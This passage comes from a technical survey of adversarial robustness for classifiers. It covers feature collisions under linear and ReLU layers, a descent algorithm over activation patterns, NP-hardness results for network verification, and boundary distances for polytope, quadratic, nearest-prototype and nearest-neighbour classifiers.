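Collisions between linear features are hard to find. The attacker can make u and v collide if and only if some vector n with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Ln = L(v − u), since the entries can be split evenly between the two inputs. Finding the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is the sparse recovery problem. *Strong NP-Hardness for Sparse Optimization with Concave Penalty Functions* (2015) credits Natarajan (1995) with proving that this problem is NP-hard even if the equations only have to hold approximately, and extends such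 results to a wide range of objectives. For any fixed k, we can try every set of 2k coordinates in polynomial time, but for k = 5 and 784 pixels there are more than 10^22 sets.

Recent programs for verifying trained networks combine the convex hull of the neighbourhood with enumeration. Many of them use bound propagation, which bounds each unit's output above and below by linear functions of the input. Because the bounds are linear, their extreme values are the same over the neighbourhood and its hull, and sorting finds them exactly. But bounding the outputs this way loses precision. For one MNIST network, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen could verify only 57 of the 93 images that were robust to a change in a single pixel. They could not verify any for their Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

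They therefore added the sorted bounds to CoVerD, an exact verifier. CoVerD chooses groups of pixels such that every set of k pixels lies within at least one group, then checks each group and subdivides those that fail. The sorted bounds let it use larger groups, which made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks by how many of the changed pixels lie in a chosen set. If at least l of the k changed pixels must come from that set, the largest change in a linear score still has a simple formula, which adds the l largest contributions from the set to the k − l largest from all the remaining pixels. Different networks and images need different divisions, so the program first tests a sample to estimate which division will be fastest.

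An attacker can choose five of 784 pixels in about 2.4 × 10^12 ways. Deng and colleagues tested 740 network-image pairs for which no successful five-pixel attack was known. Their program verified 641 of them within 30 minutes each, compared with 375 for CoVerD with sorted bounds and 100 for CoVerD alone. Part of the advantage comes from processing many subproblems at once on graphics processors. Across all the networks tested, the share verified fell from 99.8% for three pixels to 57% for six, so the number of pixel combinations still limits exact methods.

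### Unions of convex sets

Suppose the attacker can choose a perturbation from any of m convex sets. A collision then uses one set for u and one for v, so we can solve a convex program for each of the m² combinations and take the smallest budget. If every set is origin-symmetric and the same sets apply to all inputs, swapping the two sets doesn't change the answer, so m(m + 1)/2 programs are enough.

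We also have to check the mixed combinations. Let the attacker use either an l∞ ball of radius ε or an l1 ball of radius 10ε, and let v − u have one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1. With the l∞ ball for both inputs, the collision distance is 5, and with the l1 ball for both, it is 5.5. With the l∞ ball for v and the l1 ball for u, the collision distance is only about 0.99, because the l∞ perturbation removes nearly all of the small differences and the l1 perturbation removes most of the large one.

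This approach is efficient only if m is reasonably small. The perturbations available to an attacker who can change any k coordinates also form a union of convex sets, one for each choice of coordinates, but there are far too many sets to list.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculate how much the hull of a union can matter. Their union consists of an l1 ball of radius ε₁ and an l∞ ball of radius ε∞ in d dimensions, where neither ball contains the other. If a classifier is robust to both attacks, we can ask which other lp perturbations it must also withstand. For an arbitrary classifier, the guarantee extends up to the smallest lp norm outside the union:

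(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

A linear classifier that is robust on the union is also robust on its hull, so the guarantee extends further, to

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For d = 784, ε∞ = 1, ε₁ = 28 and p = 2, the guaranteed l2 radius is 1.39 for an arbitrary classifier and 5.29 for a linear one. The first radius is so small because the vector with one entry of 1 and 783 entries of 27/783 has an l2 norm of only 1.39 but lies on the boundary of both balls, so making it slightly longer takes it outside their union.

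The second radius follows from the dual norm. Let w be the weights of a linear classifier, scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. The classifier withstands both attacks only if its boundary is at an l2 distance of at least 28‖w‖_∞ and at least ‖w‖₁ from the input. The product of these two bounds is at least 28, because 1 = ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖_∞‖w‖₁, so the larger bound is at least √28 ≈ 5.29.

The ratio between the two radii is at most about 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10, whose inputs have more dimensions. The larger radius can also apply to some networks. A ReLU network is affine on each of many convex regions, so if both balls fit inside the region around x without reaching the decision boundary, their convex hull does too. Croce and Hein use this fact to train networks with guarantees for every p ≥ 1 at once, by pushing the edges of these regions and the decision boundaries away from the training points.

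### Rotations and shifts

A combined rotation and shift has only three parameters: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. The altered images form a curved three-dimensional surface in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This surface is far from convex, but we can search it by trying a grid of parameter values.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each image. When an image counted as correct only if the network classified every version correctly, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

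On CIFAR-10, following the gradient for 200 steps reduced accuracy only to 63%, while trying ten random transformations reduced it to 20%. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss, as a function of the angle and the shifts, has many poor local maxima, and that the angles that fool a network often form several separate intervals. Random search was therefore more effective here than following the gradient, since there were only a few parameters to search.

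An attack can lie between the points of a grid, so checking the grid can't rule out attacks at the angles it skips unless we also know how fast the scores can change with the angle. In practice, the gaps seem to matter little. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly more than the grid of 775. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of ten parameters would give 10 billion versions of every image.

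For shifts by whole pixels, the search for collisions is exact and works with any feature extractor. If the attacker can shift an image by up to three pixels in each direction, the image has 49 possible versions. We compute the features of all 49 versions of u and all 49 versions of v, and look for a match. If the attacker can also add noise from a convex set, each neighbourhood is a union of 49 convex sets, and searching for collisions between linear features takes 49² = 2,401 convex programs, one for each pair of sets.

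One classifier may be unable to withstand two kinds of attack, even if both can be searched. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) analyses a classification task with one highly informative feature and many weak ones. Small rotations and shifts can move the informative feature to any of 49 positions. A model can withstand these moves by ignoring all 49 positions, but it then relies on the weak features, which l∞ noise can overwhelm.

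### Discrete substitutions

Some inputs are lists of separate items, such as the words of a sentence, and the attacker may replace each item with one from a short list of substitutes. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible versions, but collisions are easy to check when the classifier sees the full sentence. If the attacker can choose each word independently, two sentences of the same length collide exactly when their lists of permitted words overlap at every position.

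The best attack on a halfspace is also easy to compute. If each word has its own list of numbers and the score is a weighted sum of all these numbers, the attack chooses for each word the substitute that lowers the score most. With a limit of k substitutions, it replaces the k words whose chosen substitutes lower the score most. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen point out that their bounds for changed pixels also apply to this setting if we enclose each word's possible lists of numbers in a box.

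Linear features remove this independence, because a change in one position can offset a change in another. Let u = (0, 0, 0, 0), and suppose that the attacker can change any of its entries, but only to 3, 5, 8 and 9 respectively. The only feature is the sum of the entries, and v is an input that the attacker can't change. A collision is possible if the feature of v is 16, because 3 + 5 + 8 = 16, but not if it is 10. The convex hull allows every sum from 0 to 25, so using it would wrongly imply that a collision is possible at 10.

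The subset-sum problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and it is NP-hard. With one feature and small whole numbers, a table of the achievable sums solves it quickly. With many features, the number of possible combinations of sums can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-hard even if all weights and entries are 0 or 1.

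## Networks with ReLU layers

The collision problem can lose its convexity even when the neighbourhood is convex, if the features are not linear. Many neural networks contain layers of ReLUs. One such layer computes

f(x) = max(Lx + k, 0),

where the maximum applies to each feature separately.

Suppose the only feature is max(x, 0) on the number line, with u = 1 and v = 3. The attacker can create a collision by moving both inputs to 2, or by moving u to −1 and v to −2, where the feature is 0 for both. The average of these two attacks moves u to 0.5 and v to 0, which have different features. Two numbers have the same feature if they are equal or if neither is positive. Each condition describes a convex set of pairs, but the union of the two sets is not convex.

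### One cone program for each activation pattern

A ReLU is active if its input is positive, and the activation pattern of x is the list of ReLUs active at x. Wherever the pattern stays the same, f is a linear feature extractor with some features fixed at 0.

Let ũ = u + δ and ṽ = v + δ′ be the perturbed inputs. After a single ReLU layer, inputs with the same features have the same activation pattern, because a ReLU is active exactly when its feature is positive. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore split the problem by pattern. For a given pattern, a collision has to satisfy two conditions:

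- Each active ReLU receives the same input from ũ as from ṽ, and this input is at least 0.
- Each inactive ReLU receives an input of at most 0 from ũ and at most 0 from ṽ.

These are linear equations and inequalities in δ and δ′, so the pairs (δ, δ′) that satisfy them form a convex polyhedron, which may be unbounded. Minimising ε over this polyhedron, with δ and δ′ in εB, is a cone program. The collision distance is the smallest optimal value among these programs.

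There can be too many programs to solve. If the 300-unit layer from the earlier MNIST example has rank 300, Lx + k can take any value in 300 dimensions, so all 2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90 patterns occur. None of the polyhedra is empty, because the attacker can always move both inputs to the same point. With only two input coordinates, the number would be manageable, since 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions.

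Inactive ReLUs make collisions easier for the attacker because they impose no equation. If an attack switches off every ReLU for both inputs, all the features are 0 and the inputs collide, however far apart they are. Any collision of the linear features Lx + k is still a collision after the ReLUs, so a ReLU layer can lower a collision distance but never raise it. The same is true of any later layer.

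In a deeper network, only the last layer's pattern has to match. For example, if the first layer computes max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0) and the second adds them, the final feature is |x|. The inputs 2 and −2 collide although they activate different ReLUs in the first layer. For a network with layers of 300 and 200 ReLUs, we have to choose a first-layer pattern for each of the two inputs and a shared second-layer pattern, which gives up to 2^800 combinations.

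### Why opposite perturbations are no longer enough

Bhagoji and colleagues give an example with two ReLUs in the plane, f(x) = (max(x₁, 0), max(x₂, 0)), and an l2 budget. The inputs are u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Solving the program for each of the four patterns gives these results:

| Active ReLUs | u moves to | v moves to | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (5.56, 0) | (5.56, 0) | 6.07 |
| first only | (4, 0) | (4, −5) | 5 |
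| second only | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 10.30 |
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, −5) | 9 |

The collision distance is 5. The perturbations are (3, −4) and (−5, 0), which both have length 5 but are not opposites. The second input can keep its second coordinate of −5 because the ReLU turns every negative number into 0. Moving both inputs to their midpoint, (5, −0.5), would require perturbations of length about 6.02.

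For linear features, we could replace δ and δ′ with (δ − δ′)/2 and its negative, because this preserves the difference between the perturbed inputs and a linear equation depends only on that difference. But the replacement also moves the midpoint of the perturbed inputs to the midpoint of u and v, which can switch ReLUs on or off because the sign conditions apply to ũ and ṽ separately. Here, it would move u to (5, 2) and v to (5, −3) with a budget of only 4.47, but the features would be (5, 2) and (5, 0).

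If we required δ′ = −δ, the best attack would use (4, −4) and its negative, at a budget of 5.66. We therefore have to keep both perturbations in the program. The choice of norm doesn't change this. Under the l∞ norm, the collision distance is 4 and the midpoint requires a budget of 4.5. Under the l1 norm, they are 6 and 8.5, respectively.

### A descent from the midpoint

Since solving every program is out of the question, Bhagoji and colleagues search from one polyhedron to the next. For a single layer, their algorithm works as follows:

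1. Start with the activation pattern of the midpoint of u and v. Moving both inputs there is a collision, so the polyhedron for this pattern is not empty.
2. Solve the cone program for the current pattern exactly.
3. Look at the dual variables of the sign conditions. A positive dual variable means that the condition is holding the budget up, so relaxing it would allow a smaller one.
4. If a ReLU has positive dual variables for both ũ and ṽ, switch its state in the pattern.
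5. Repeat from step 2 until the pattern stays the same or the budget stops falling.

A sign condition can have a positive dual variable only if the ReLU's input is exactly 0. If this is true for both perturbed inputs, the current collision also lies in the polyhedron on the other side, so switching cannot make the result worse. If it is true for only one, the other may be well inside the current region, and switching could make the current collision invalid.

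In an example with the same two ReLUs, u = (−1, 4) and v = (3, −5). Only the first ReLU is active at the midpoint (1, −0.5), and moving both inputs there requires a budget of 4.92. The first cone program moves u to (0, 0) and the first coordinate of v to 0, which reduces the budget to 4.12. Both inputs to the first ReLU are now 0, and an interior-point solver returns positive dual variables for both of that ReLU's sign conditions. The algorithm then switches this ReLU off. In the new polyhedron, the first coordinate of u can stay at −1 and only the second has to decrease, so the budget falls to 4. No further switch is possible, and 4 is the true collision distance.

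For deeper networks, the algorithm tracks the earlier layers separately for u and v and switches their ReLUs independently, but in the last layer it switches ReLUs only for both inputs together.

The algorithm always stops, because there are finitely many polyhedra and it never visits the same one twice. Each step takes polynomial time, but no polynomial bound on the number of steps is known. Bhagoji and colleagues compare this with the simplex method, and suspect that inputs needing extremely many steps exist but are unlikely to arise in practice.

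A more serious limitation is that the algorithm may find only a local minimum. Let the features be max(x₁ + 10x₂, 0) and max(−x₁ + 10x₂, 0), with u = (−5, 1) and v = (5, 1). Both ReLUs are active at the midpoint (0, 1). As long as they stay active, the two features determine the input completely, so u and v must move to the same point, which requires a budget of 5. No sign condition is binding there, so the algorithm stops. But if the attacker lowers the second coordinate of each input by 1.5, both ReLUs switch off for both inputs, and the inputs collide at less than a third of that budget.

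An overestimate like this still gives a valid lower bound on the loss. The two inputs can collide with a budget of 5, so an edge between them in the conflict graph is correct at that budget. At budgets from 1.5 to just below 5, the graph is missing that edge. Missing edges mean fewer restrictions on the classifier, so the calculated minimum loss may be too low but is never too high.

### What small networks discard

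Bhagoji and colleagues used the algorithm on two-class tasks from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with l2 budgets from 2 to 6. Their main network had layers of 300 and 200 ReLUs followed by two outputs, and they also tested a small convolutional network. For each layer, they built the conflict graph for the training images and calculated the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier on top of that layer could achieve.

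They compared three ways of training the networks:

- Standard training uses unaltered images.
- Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered within a fixed budget.
- TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, separates the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie too close to the decision boundary. It minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for how much an attack can change the model's output.

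The first linear layer, which discards at least 484 of the 784 input dimensions, raised the minimum loss even in robustly trained networks. The first set of ReLUs raised it considerably further. Most features were 0 after these ReLUs, which made collisions more common and easier to find. The second linear layer raised the minimum loss only slightly, while the second set of ReLUs had a measurable effect, particularly after standard training.

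The search is exact for the first linear layer but can miss collisions after the ReLUs, so the first ReLUs must cause at least as much damage as the experiment found. The small effect of the second linear layer is harder to interpret because the search could have missed collisions both before and after it.

Narrower networks were less robust. Bhagoji and colleagues halved the width of each layer twice, leaving 75 units in the first layer, and the minimum loss rose each time. The first linear layer of the convolutional network did not raise the minimum loss. Its 20 filters turn 784 pixels into more than 10,000 numbers, so it need not lose any information.

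Training also affected how robust the features were. Standard training produced the least robust features, and adversarial training with a larger budget generally made them more robust, though with diminishing returns. Some layers trained with a larger budget were less robust than layers trained with a smaller one. TRADES produced less robust first linear layers than adversarial training did, but most of this difference disappeared by the second set of ReLUs.

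Based on these results, Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that designers should avoid layers that reduce the effective dimension of the data. Avoiding collisions keeps a robust classifier possible, but does not by itself make one easier to find. For example, a feature extractor that returns the image unchanged has the largest possible collision distances but does nothing to help a later classifier learn.

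They also adapted Auto-PGD, a standard gradient-based attack that repeatedly adjusts a perturbation to increase a model's loss, to search for collisions. The adapted attack found far fewer than the descent algorithm. One likely reason is that a collision requires exactly equal features. Gradient steps can make the features very similar, but a classifier can still distinguish them if any difference remains. Inactive ReLUs also have a gradient of 0, so they don't indicate how to change the perturbation.

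The experiments covered only small networks and simple images. ImageNet feature extractors are far deeper, and the algorithm would have to be considerably faster to handle them. The method can accommodate skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, and could be extended to max-pooling, which is also piecewise linear. It does not cover attention, the central mechanism of transformers. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so it remains nonlinear even when the activation pattern is fixed.

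### Verifying a ReLU network is hard for every norm

Work on verification first showed how hard ReLU networks are to analyse. Verification means deciding whether a network's output meets some condition, such as staying below a threshold, for every input in a given set. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that finding an input that violates such a condition is NP-complete (both NP-hard and in NP). Their proof encodes 3-SAT in a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, so it covers input sets that are boxes, as the neighbourhoods of l∞ attackers are.

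The simplest exact method solves up to 2^n linear programs for n ReLUs, one for each activation pattern. Reluplex extends the simplex method to temporarily ignore the relation between a ReLU's input and output, and it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs, and found that many of the ReLUs never needed a split. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks.

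*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. To show that the problem is in NP, the original proof used the violating input as the evidence, but didn't rule out that this input might need an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Once the pattern is known, a violating input can be found by solving a linear program, and a linear program with a solution always has one of polynomial length. They also show that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant.

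*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the smallest successful l1 perturbation to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, cover all norms at once. Their proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. Deciding whether some split of the vertices cuts edges with a positive total weight is NP-complete. The corresponding network has one input per vertex and computes

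φ(x) = Σ w_ij |x_i − x_j|,

where the sum runs over the edges. Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value, because |a| = max(a, 0) + max(−a, 0).

If x is 1 on one side of a split of the vertices and 0 on the other, φ(x) is the weight of that split, meaning the total weight of the edges it cuts. For any other x, a threshold rising from the smallest coordinate to the largest splits the vertices at each point into those above it and those below it. The threshold separates i from j over a distance of exactly |x_i − x_j|, so φ(x) is the sum of the weights of these splits, each multiplied by the distance over which it lasts. Therefore, if no split has a positive weight, φ is never positive.

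Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies φ(x) by the same number, so if φ is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to 0 as we like. By shifting the network, we can move these points into any set that contains a small ball. The network alone therefore makes verification hard for l2 balls, l∞ balls, ellipsoids and every other bounded, absorbing B, at every positive budget.

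The norm still affects whether a failure of robustness has a short proof. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a proof checkable in polynomial time. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness problems for ReLU networks are in coNP under the l1 and l∞ norms, again using activation patterns. The argument does not extend to l2 because the constraints are no longer linear. The l2 problem is not necessarily much harder in practice, since each pattern still gives a convex program.

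According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), verification is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide, if each network runs repeatedly on its own output.

The problem is easier when inputs have few coordinates. For a network with d input coordinates and h hidden layers of n ReLUs each, an algorithm can list all the linear regions in roughly n^(hd) steps. This is polynomial in n for fixed h and d, but the exponent grows with both. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can keep the exponent independent of d, even for one hidden layer.

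They also concluded that listing the regions is essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, which is unproven, says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The NP-hardness results do not depend on it.

The same paper covers the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Computing it is NP-hard for one hidden layer under every lp norm, and also for p below 1. For networks whose output is a convex function of the input, however, the difficulty depends on the norm. Such a function is steepest far from the origin, and we need to check only the directions of the unit ball's corners. The l1 ball has 2d corners, so the calculation takes polynomial time, whereas the l∞ ball has 2^d.

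### Injective layers and the hardness of collisions

An injective layer causes no collisions of its own, and every collision distance is half the gauge of v − u. A linear layer can be injective with as many features as inputs, but a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many. We can ignore biases, which don't affect whether a ReLU layer is injective. Without them, the ReLUs that are active at a typical point x are inactive at −x and vice versa, and each of the two groups has to determine the input by itself. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so an injective ReLU layer on them needs at least 1,568 units.

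A ReLU layer is injective exactly when the active ReLUs determine the input in every region. A layer with enough units can still fail this condition, and there may be exponentially many regions to check. Froese and colleagues (2024) prove that deciding whether a single ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, even if each unit depends on only two inputs.

They also give an algorithm that takes about (d + 1)^d times a polynomial number of steps. It looks for a region where the active ReLUs leave some direction undetermined, adding one active ReLU at a time. At each stage, at most d + 1 candidates cover all the remaining possibilities, and d independent choices fully determine the input. For 300 units and five inputs, this reduces the main factor in the running time from 300^5, about 2.4 trillion, to 7,776. For 784 pixels, that factor would still be about 10^2270.

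Depth makes the problem harder. In the later paper, Froese and colleagues show that with two or more hidden layers, the dependence on d can no longer be confined to a separate factor like (d + 1)^d, under the same standard assumption as before. Their proof adds one more input t to a network φ and uses the features x and

h(x, t) = t − 2 max(t, 0) + 2 max(t − φ(x), 0).

If φ(x) is 0 or negative, h always increases with t, so the features determine the input. If φ(x) is positive, h rises until t = 0, falls until t = φ(x), and then rises again, so different values of t can give the same features.

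This fold also makes collision distances hard to compute. Let φ be the network for weighted graphs, and let u and v have x = 0, with t = −1 for u and t = 1 for v. If no split of the graph has a positive weight, the features are injective and the collision distance is 1 in every lp norm. If some split has a positive weight W, the attacker can add 1/W to the coordinates on one side of the split in both u and v. This makes φ(x) = 1 and h = −1 for both inputs, so they collide. Here the best perturbations move both inputs in the same direction, whereas linear features always allow an optimal attack with opposite perturbations.

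Multiplying all the weights by a large enough number makes the perturbation in the second attack as small as we like, but the distance stays at 1 when no such split exists. An algorithm that approximated collision distances to within any fixed factor could therefore be used to decide whether the split exists. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an approximation for every network with two hidden ReLU layers, even though the perturbation set is an ordinary lp ball.

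## Reaching the decision boundary of a fixed classifier

The boundary distance depends on the whole classifier, not only on its feature extractor. The target region is the set of inputs that get another label, and its shape matters as much as the shape of B. For the ReLU networks of the previous section, computing this distance is NP-hard for every bounded, absorbing B. For simpler classifiers, the difficulty depends largely on whether the attacker must enter a convex region or leave one.

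### Entering and leaving a convex region

Suppose that the target region R is convex. The boundary distance is then the value of

min ε subject to δ ∈ εB, x + δ ∈ R.

This is a convex program, and we can solve it efficiently if both B and R allow efficient optimisation. For example, some anomaly detectors accept every input inside a certain ball and flag the rest, so an intruder has to move their input into that ball.

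Suppose instead that the inputs with the same label as x form a convex region C. The attacker has to leave C, and the region outside a convex set is usually not convex. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, study two-label classifiers where one label's region is convex, and note that minimising a convex function outside a convex set is generally hard.

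Leaving is easy if C is a polytope and we know its inequalities aⱼ·x ≤ bⱼ. The attacker only has to break one of them, so we can apply the formula for the distance to a hyperplane to each inequality and take the minimum:

boundary distance = min over j of (bⱼ − aⱼ·x) / ‖aⱼ‖∗.

Redundant inequalities don't change the formula's result, because the attacker can't violate one without also violating another that is at least as close. The formula covers linear classifiers with many labels, which choose the label with the highest score. With ten labels, each label's region has at most nine sides, one for each other label.

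An example is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), which is the set where x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 and 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 12. One attacker starts inside the triangle at (1, 1) and has to leave, while another starts outside at (5, −1) and has to enter.

| Norm | From (1, 1) to x₁ = 0 | To x₂ = 0 | To the slanted side | Distance to leave | Distance to enter from (5, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
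| l∞ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| l1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2 |

The attacker outside violates only the inequality x₂ ≥ 0. Moving up by 1 would satisfy it, but would lead to (5, 0), which is beyond the slanted side. The nearest point that satisfies all three inequalities is the corner (4, 0). Distances to single sides therefore give only a lower bound, and we need the convex program to find the exact distance.

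If inputs must stay in a valid range, the formula for leaving a polytope becomes one small convex program per side. This can be a problem when we know the polytope only by its corners, because it may have exponentially many sides, as the l1 ball does.

### Quadratic classifiers

A region with a curved boundary has no finite list of sides, and the difficulty of leaving it can depend on the norm. Take any graph, with one input coordinate for each vertex, and let C be the set where

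Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² ≤ c,

with the sum running over the edges. C is convex, so entering it from outside is a convex program. To leave it from x = 0 with budget ε, the attacker has to make the sum exceed c.

The sum is a convex function, so over a polytope it is largest at a corner. The corners of an l∞ ball have coordinates ε and −ε, and each edge whose ends have opposite signs adds 4ε² to the sum. The l∞ boundary distance is therefore √(c/(4m)), where m is the number of edges in the largest cut, so it is NP-hard to compute. At a corner of an l1 ball, only one coordinate is nonzero, and the sum is ε² times the number of edges at that vertex, so the l1 attacker picks the vertex with the most edges. The l2 boundary distance follows from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which standard methods compute quickly. For a triangle graph with c = 8, the distances are 1 for l∞, 1.63 for l2 and 2 for l1.

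*On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) analyses classifiers that assign labels by the sign of a polynomial, under l∞ perturbations. When the polynomial has degree 1, the classifier is linear and finding the best attack takes linear time. Checking whether a degree-2 classifier is robust at a single point is NP-hard.

They also give an efficient approximation for all quadratic classifiers, including those for which neither region is convex. For any budget ε, their algorithm either proves that no attack exists within ε or, with high probability, finds one within Kε√(log d), where K is a constant and d is the number of coordinates. It first solves a semidefinite program that replaces each coordinate of the perturbation with a vector of length at most ε. It then uses a random Gaussian vector to turn these vectors back into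 numbers. This step preserves the program's value on average, but individual numbers can exceed ε, and the largest of the d numbers is typically too big by a factor of order √(log d).

A much better factor is unlikely. An efficient algorithm that reduced it to γ would also approximate the maximum of a quadratic form over vectors of signs to within a factor of order γ². That problem is well studied, and the best known efficient algorithm for it achieves only log d. Awasthi and colleagues also show that if some quadratic classifier is robust to budget ε on all the data, they can efficiently learn one with low error at a budget smaller by a factor of order √(log d).

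### Nearest-prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier stores a few labelled points, called prototypes, and gives each input the label of the nearest one. The norm used to find the nearest prototype can differ from the norm used to measure the attacker's perturbation. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, worked out the complexity of computing the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary for every combination of the l1, l2 and l∞ norms, with inputs restricted to values between 0 and 1.

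| Norm used by the classifier | l1 attacker | l2 attacker | l∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | linear programs | quadratic programs | linear programs |
| l1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| l∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The first row is easy because the points at least as close to w′ as to w form a halfspace. Expanding ‖x − w′‖₂² ≤ ‖x − w‖₂² cancels the squared terms in x and leaves a linear inequality. The attacker has to reach a point that is at least as close to some rival prototype as to every prototype of the original class. For each rival prototype, these points form a convex polyhedron. The boundary distance is the smallest distance to any of these polyhedra, so we need one program per rival prototype. The limits on the inputs only add linear inequalities, so the programs in this row are linear or quadratic with or without them.

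For example, let one class have prototypes at (0, 0) and (3, 3), let the other have a single prototype at (4, 0), and let x = (0, 2). An input is at least as close to (4, 0) as to (0, 0) when x₁ ≥ 2, and at least as close to (4, 0) as to (3, 3) when x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ −1. The nearest point that satisfies both is (2, 1), so the boundary distance is √5 ≈ 2.24 in l2, 2 in l∞ and 3 in l1. If we ignored the prototype at (3, 3), the l2 distance would be only 2.

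Such comparisons between two prototypes always give a lower bound, and without limits on the inputs the bound has a simple formula:

(‖x − w′‖₂² − ‖x − w‖₂²) / (2‖w − w′‖∗).

Voráček and Hein found that the best of these bounds is often exact, because the nearest point for one pair of prototypes frequently satisfies the other inequalities too. The l2 classifiers they trained with these bounds had better l2 guarantees on MNIST than the neural networks in their comparison. On CIFAR-10, classifiers that use lp distances on raw pixels are not competitive.

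If the classifier measures distance in the l1 norm, the points closer to one prototype than to another no longer form a halfspace, and the region may not be convex. An l∞ attacker can still find the best attack easily, by moving every coordinate towards the rival prototype as far as the budget allows, stopping if the coordinate reaches the prototype's value. Moving a coordinate by t in this direction reduces the distance to the rival by t and the distance to any other prototype by at most t, so it never makes the attack worse. Under an l1 or l2 budget, moving one coordinate leaves less of the budget for the others, so the attacker has to choose which ones to move.

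### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores the whole training set and labels an input by majority vote among the k closest examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the classifier's boundary distance in order to explain a decision by the smallest change to the input that would reverse it, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. In one example with k = 1, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white image changes its classification from 4 to 9. The paper uses the same norm to find the nearest neighbours and to measure the size of the change.

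For the l2 norm and any fixed odd k, the smallest perturbation that changes a k-nearest-neighbor classifier's label can be found in polynomial time. To change the label, the perturbed input must be at least as close to some (k + 1)/2 examples of the new label as it is to all but (k − 1)/2 examples of the old one. Each choice of these two groups of examples defines a convex polyhedron, and a quadratic program finds the point in it nearest to the original input. The number of choices grows quickly with k, and is about 2.6 trillion for k = 5 with 500 examples per class.

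Barceló and colleagues show that this growth is probably unavoidable. The problem is NP-complete if k is part of the input, and under a standard assumption no algorithm can keep the exponent of the running time independent of k. Their proof turns a graph into a set of examples, one for each vertex, all at the same distance α from the origin. Two of these examples are at distance α from each other if an edge joins their vertices, and slightly further apart if not. The attacker starts at the origin, next to m examples of the opposite label, and k is 2m − 1. To reverse the vote, the attacker has to get at least as close to m of the vertex examples as to the origin. The cheapest way costs

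α √(m / (2(m + 1)))

if the graph contains m vertices that are all joined to one another, and more if it does not. Finding such a group, called a clique, is a standard NP-hard problem.

With the l1 norm, the problem is NP-complete even for k = 1 and a single example of each class. Let the examples be h = (2, 4) and g = (3, 5), with the attacker at the origin, which is closer to h. Raising the first coordinate from 0 to 2 reduces the distances to both examples equally, so the attacker remains closer to h by the same amount. Raising it from 2 to 3 brings the attacker closer to g and further from h, making the two distances equal. The l1 boundary distance is therefore 3. Changing only the second coordinate would require raising it by 5.

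Changing a coordinate thus gives the attacker no benefit until the change reaches a certain size. With many coordinates, the attacker faces a knapsack problem, which means choosing items with sufficient total value and the lowest total weight. Like the proof for the partition problem, this proof needs numbers with many digits.

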